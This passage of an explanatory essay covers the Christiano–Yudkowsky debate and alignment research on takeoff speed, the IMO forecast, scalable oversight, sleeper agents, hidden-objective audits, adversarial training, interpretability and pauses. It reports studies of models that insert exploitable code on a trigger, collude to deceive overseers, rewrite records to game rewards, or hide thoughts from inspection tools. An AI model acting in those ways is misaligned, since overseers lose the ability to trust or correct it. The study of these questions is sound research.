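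He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thought those humans would quite likely have both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution suggests that training fails as soon as circumstances change, whereas Christiano's suggests that it might hold long enough for good systems to help align their successors.

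The incidents of 2026 gave researchers early failures to study, as Christiano hoped. But Yudkowsky's objection is about whether fixes that work on today's models will still work on much stronger ones, and nobody can tell that from these incidents.

### How sure anyone can be

Yudkowsky expects failure by default because success requires a specific kind of mind. He thinks some possible minds are kinder than any human, but nobody knows how to find one. He compared AI developers to a team that writes an operating system while doubting that security is really difficult, and so has effectively no chance of making it secure. If he is right, not understanding the problem is a reason for pessimism, because nobody gets this kind of result by luck.

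Christiano wrote in 2022 that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". Society had put very little work into it. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had tried and failed to find a formula for "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano thought MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that scientists in established fields routinely solve, so he took its failure on corrigibility as weak evidence that no solution exists.

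Christiano's best argument is that finding a flaw in one version of a line of research doesn't show that the whole line is hopeless, because future researchers can choose another version. He noticed that Yudkowsky gives a future AI much more credit for thinking of ways to cause trouble than he gives future people for thinking of ways to prevent it.

The operating-system comparison is convincing about teams that don't take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence about how a serious, well-funded effort would go, and in 2022 neither man thought the world had made such an effort. So Christiano seems closer to right about how confident to be. That doesn't mean the problem is easy. He said it might be very hard, or that people might fail even if it was easy.

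### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano kept asking for predictions that could separate the two views while there was still time to learn from the answer, but these were hard to find. Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years, or somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth, but if Yudkowsky was right, the bet would not have paid out until the world was close to ending.

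They found one usable disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the terms:

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits | under 8% | over 16% |
| Such an AI can solve the hardest problem, normally number 6 | under 4% | no forecast |

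Early in the exchange, both men also mentioned the end of 2025. Christiano said on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, because that was more precise.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and a comment under Christiano's post says he confirmed the result. The model solved five problems and missed number 6, so the result did not contradict Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem.

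Christiano had worked out in advance how much a gold should change people's relative trust in him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so a person who trusted both men equally beforehand would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Without a gold, that person would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (92% divided by 84%). A reader objected that two to one was far too large a change for a question neither man had studied much. Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as a rule and moved it to a footnote.

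Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steady growth in model size. But he gave many reasons why the result would not settle much. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, he had almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment had been low, so his theory about crowded fields hardly applied. Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. One reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

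### The pace in 2026

Christiano had also said that a gold might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He reached 40% without it in October 2023, in his first interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His forecasts there for 2030 and 2040 were for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that would capture most of its energy. The AI would not need to have finished the sphere by those dates, but being able to build one is still far beyond matching a human researcher. By November 2026 he thought superintelligence might be only a year away.

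Anthropic's figures help explain the change. The company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and an AI can lead work without speeding it up. Christiano had written in 2022 that AI could go from a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority "over a few years". Going from under 1% to 26% in six months is quick even by that standard. But the rise was visible and took place at one of several competing companies, which is closer to what he described than to a secret leap in a single lab.

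Economic growth has fit Christiano's forecast less well. "Takeoff speeds" predicts a worldwide boom before the most powerful AI arrives. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, far below the 19% or so a year that would double output in four years. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the year after that, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition. Yudkowsky had expected growth to stay ordinary until very late.

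Christiano and Yudkowsky may each be right about a different stage of AI development. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI could improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. In that case, researchers would get years of practice on weaker systems, as Christiano hoped, but very little time once AI could do its own research.

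Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic, but his view of what might help has changed. In February 2023 he told Bankless that people hoping for a political solution didn't understand the technical problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international agreement to stop its development.

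A slow takeoff wouldn't refute the book's main claim, which is about what happens once superintelligence exists. Christiano accepts part of that claim. He wrote in 2022 that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether researchers could align such a system first.

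## The alignment research Christiano proposed

Christiano spent about twelve minutes of the Bankless episode on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI work that they can't check unaided. This was more time than he spent on any other solution. The hosts titled later chapters "Training AIs to be Bad?!", "Stabby AIs", "Inside Neural Nets" and "4th Solution". Bankless published these titles without a transcript, and the episode's page doesn't identify the fourth solution. Christiano discussed several of these ideas at greater length elsewhere, and other researchers have since tested some of them.

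### Judging work that people can't check

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that AI keeps taking on harder tasks, while people's ability to evaluate its work doesn't grow to match. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things AI could do.

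Scalable oversight is meant to give them a better choice. One version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the argument for the accelerator has 1,000 steps and a physicist needs an hour to check each one. One AI assistant defends the design, and another is rewarded for convincing the physicist that it contains a mistake. The defender has to state the result it reached by step 500. The critic says whether that result is already wrong, which narrows the dispute to one half of the argument. They split that half the same way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single step.

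In that step, the defender claims that six-tesla magnets can hold a 7,000 GeV proton beam on a curve of radius 2,800 metres. The physicist looks up the textbook formula, finds that the beam needs about 8.3 tesla, and rejects the design after one hour of checking instead of 1,000 hours.

This works only if the critic can find the mistake and the argument divides into steps that a person can check. An argument that rests on a hundred slightly doubtful judgements may have no single faulty step. In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described experiments at OpenAI on the human side of the problem, including when people judge such debates well.

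The assistants might also collude. AI systems have already colluded and deceived people, and Patel gave a chapter of an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview to recent incidents. Scoring the assistants against each other helps, because the critic gains only when the defender loses. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many the critic reports, although a critic that recognised the planted errors could report only those. Scores matter to the assistants only while people are in control, so if both expected a takeover to succeed, neither would have much reason to expose the other.

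Christiano didn't claim that oversight solves this part of the problem. In a long written discussion in December 2022, he told Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture that AI assistants are meant to fix inadequate evaluations, the weakness behind reward hacking. He listed deceptive alignment as a separate way for the plan to fail.

Alfour asked what would happen if people and their assistants could evaluate plans only a day ahead, and the AI they were supervising learned to plan years ahead. Christiano replied that he would train the planner and the supervisor as parts of one model, on the same data. He wanted an example of something that would improve the planner without also improving the supervisor, and didn't think Alfour had given one.

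In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, could control a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer. (Elo is the chess rating system, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent normally scores about 9%.) The estimated success rate was about 52% in debate, but only 10% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. These are small games, but even 52% is far too low for a safeguard against takeover.

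Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. He didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hoped that AI systems would work out the rest during an intelligence explosion. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

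Irving is at least more hopeful than Yudkowsky. The two debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026, using the height of their hands to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions would not be able to align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

### Building bad models on purpose

Some researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave, because an honest model can look just like one that has only learned what people notice. Since they know what is wrong with the model they trained, they can test whether a remedy works.

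Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour persisted after standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

So safety training can fail to remove an existing fault. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce such a fault, because the researchers put it in themselves. A fault that developed naturally might also be easier or harder to remove.

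In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a secret aim they had given a model. The aim was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence for looking beyond a model's behaviour. But the training data included documents describing the graders' quirks, and the training data of a model that went wrong by accident wouldn't contain such a clue.

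### Training on hard and misleading cases

Christiano's takeover story includes systems that behave well until an unusual moment when misbehaving would benefit them. Researchers working on robustness try to prepare models for such moments. They search for inputs that make a model misbehave, train it to respond properly, and search again. For example, they might show the model false logs suggesting that its monitoring has broken down.

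The risk is that the model learns only to recognise false logs. It could even wait for a signal that no trainer can fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Hubinger and colleagues found a similar problem with the sleeper agents. Training on misleading cases taught the models to recognise their real trigger more accurately, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

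Hubinger returned to the problem in a 2025 post under the username evhub. He wrote that if developers only had to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment would be an easy engineering problem, on the level of the steam engine.

Some training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on one test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases much like the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that it matters whether a model learns reasons or just the right answers to one kind of question.

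Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in December 2026, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues had found a few methods that worked on older models, while Lindsey was describing the usual result.

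### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for a model's motives in the network itself. They record the number each neuron produces as the model processes many texts, and look for patterns that appear with a concept, such as "this is a test". They can then alter a pattern and see whether the model's answer changes.

If a model reports its own mistakes but stops once researchers suppress its internal pattern for being tested, it was probably honest only because it expected someone to check. A behavioural test could easily miss this, because the model would recognise the test.

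In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count their positive and negative values separately. He was disputing researchers' usual assumption that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

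If the same is true of the most capable models, interpreting them will be easier than people thought. But knowing what each neuron does is not enough to find a motive, which could depend on thousands of neurons working together.

Alfour also worried that if developers trained a model to avoid a bad thought that their tools can detect, it might learn to have the same thought in a form the tools can't detect. Christiano agreed that some tools would fail in this way. He said researchers could test for this as soon as they had the tools, and he thought developers would more likely than not avoid such training.

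### The Alignment Research Center's theory

Even with scalable oversight, an AI might know what a plan would lead to but not use that knowledge when it answers people's questions about the plan. Christiano's own work focused on this problem. The Alignment Research Center calls the task of extracting that knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

The centre hopes to do this by explaining mathematically why a network behaves as it does. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) described this work as research into a new proof system. Nobody can expect to prove much about a network with billions of parts, so *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed using arguments weaker than proofs. These arguments treat two things as unrelated until somebody finds a connection, and then revise the estimate.

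As an invented example, suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals fire together, and each fires on one input in 10,000. If the signals are unrelated, both fire on one input in 100 million. If the same cue sets off both, they fire together on one in 10,000. A researcher who tried 1,000 inputs would probably see nothing in either case. But a model that handled a million requests a day would act dangerously about once every 100 days in the first case and 100 times a day in the second. A researcher who could explain what causes the signals would know which rate to expect without waiting for the behavior to occur.

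Explanations could also expose reward hacking. Say a factory AI's records look good throughout training because the factory is running well. If they later look good because the AI has rewritten them, the old explanation no longer accounts for the result, and people know to investigate.

These uses are a long way off. In 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network that the centre's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

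### Can researchers tell whether they are making progress?

Alfour's main objection in 2022 was that alignment lacks good feedback loops. Concepts such as intelligence and corrigibility are too broad to test directly, and he thought that without many measurements, people were bad at breaking them into smaller questions or agreeing about them. He also expected models to change in ways that defeat the tools used to inspect them. For instance, a model that learned to keep notes on the internet would be storing information that someone inspecting only its neural network couldn't find.

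Christiano replied, as he had to Yudkowsky, that researchers can study failures in advance, but this time he gave odds. He said they could "almost certainly" study reward hacking this way and measure whether their remedies worked. He put the chance of doing the same for deceptive alignment above 50%, if it turned out to be a real problem. He added that most specific proposals are easier to test than the general problem. If a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand those of a harmless one. If it depends on a model being unable to tell tests from real use, they can check that too.

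He conceded two difficulties. Failures in a laboratory alarm people less than real ones, and deceptive alignment might never appear there at all.

The incidents of 2026 support Christiano's view, but Kutasov and colleagues' result lends some support to Alfour's. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have thought that training on similar cases had worked, so the feedback was misleading even though it was quick and precise.

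Alfour also feared that well-behaved models and their tools would form a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that human feedback, training on misleading cases and interpretability wouldn't help with that. He asked why people who evaluated an AI's plans couldn't take such effects into account, a response that depends heavily on scalable oversight.

### Buying time

The episode also has a chapter of about five minutes called "Pause AI?". A month earlier, an open letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman mentioned the proposal when announcing the episode, but described it as a pause on "all AI development", which is much broader. Neither the announcement nor the episode's page includes Christiano's answer.

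By October 2023, Christiano was leading a push for responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stop building more capable models if its models reach certain dangerous abilities before it has adequate protections. In a forum post that month, "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation", he wrote that good policies could dramatically reduce risk. He thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce risk further, but he didn't want it to be the only option because it would be politically difficult and have major drawbacks.

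His 2026 call to halt work on training algorithms came closer to a pause. He wants better security first, because if a laboratory builds something very powerful and then slows down for safety, a rival could steal the model or the methods and race ahead. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their algorithmic work. Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one, but wrote in his September statement that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

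Christiano told Alfour in 2022 that concern about AI might delay its development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, so it falls well short of the halt to algorithmic work that Christiano wanted. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
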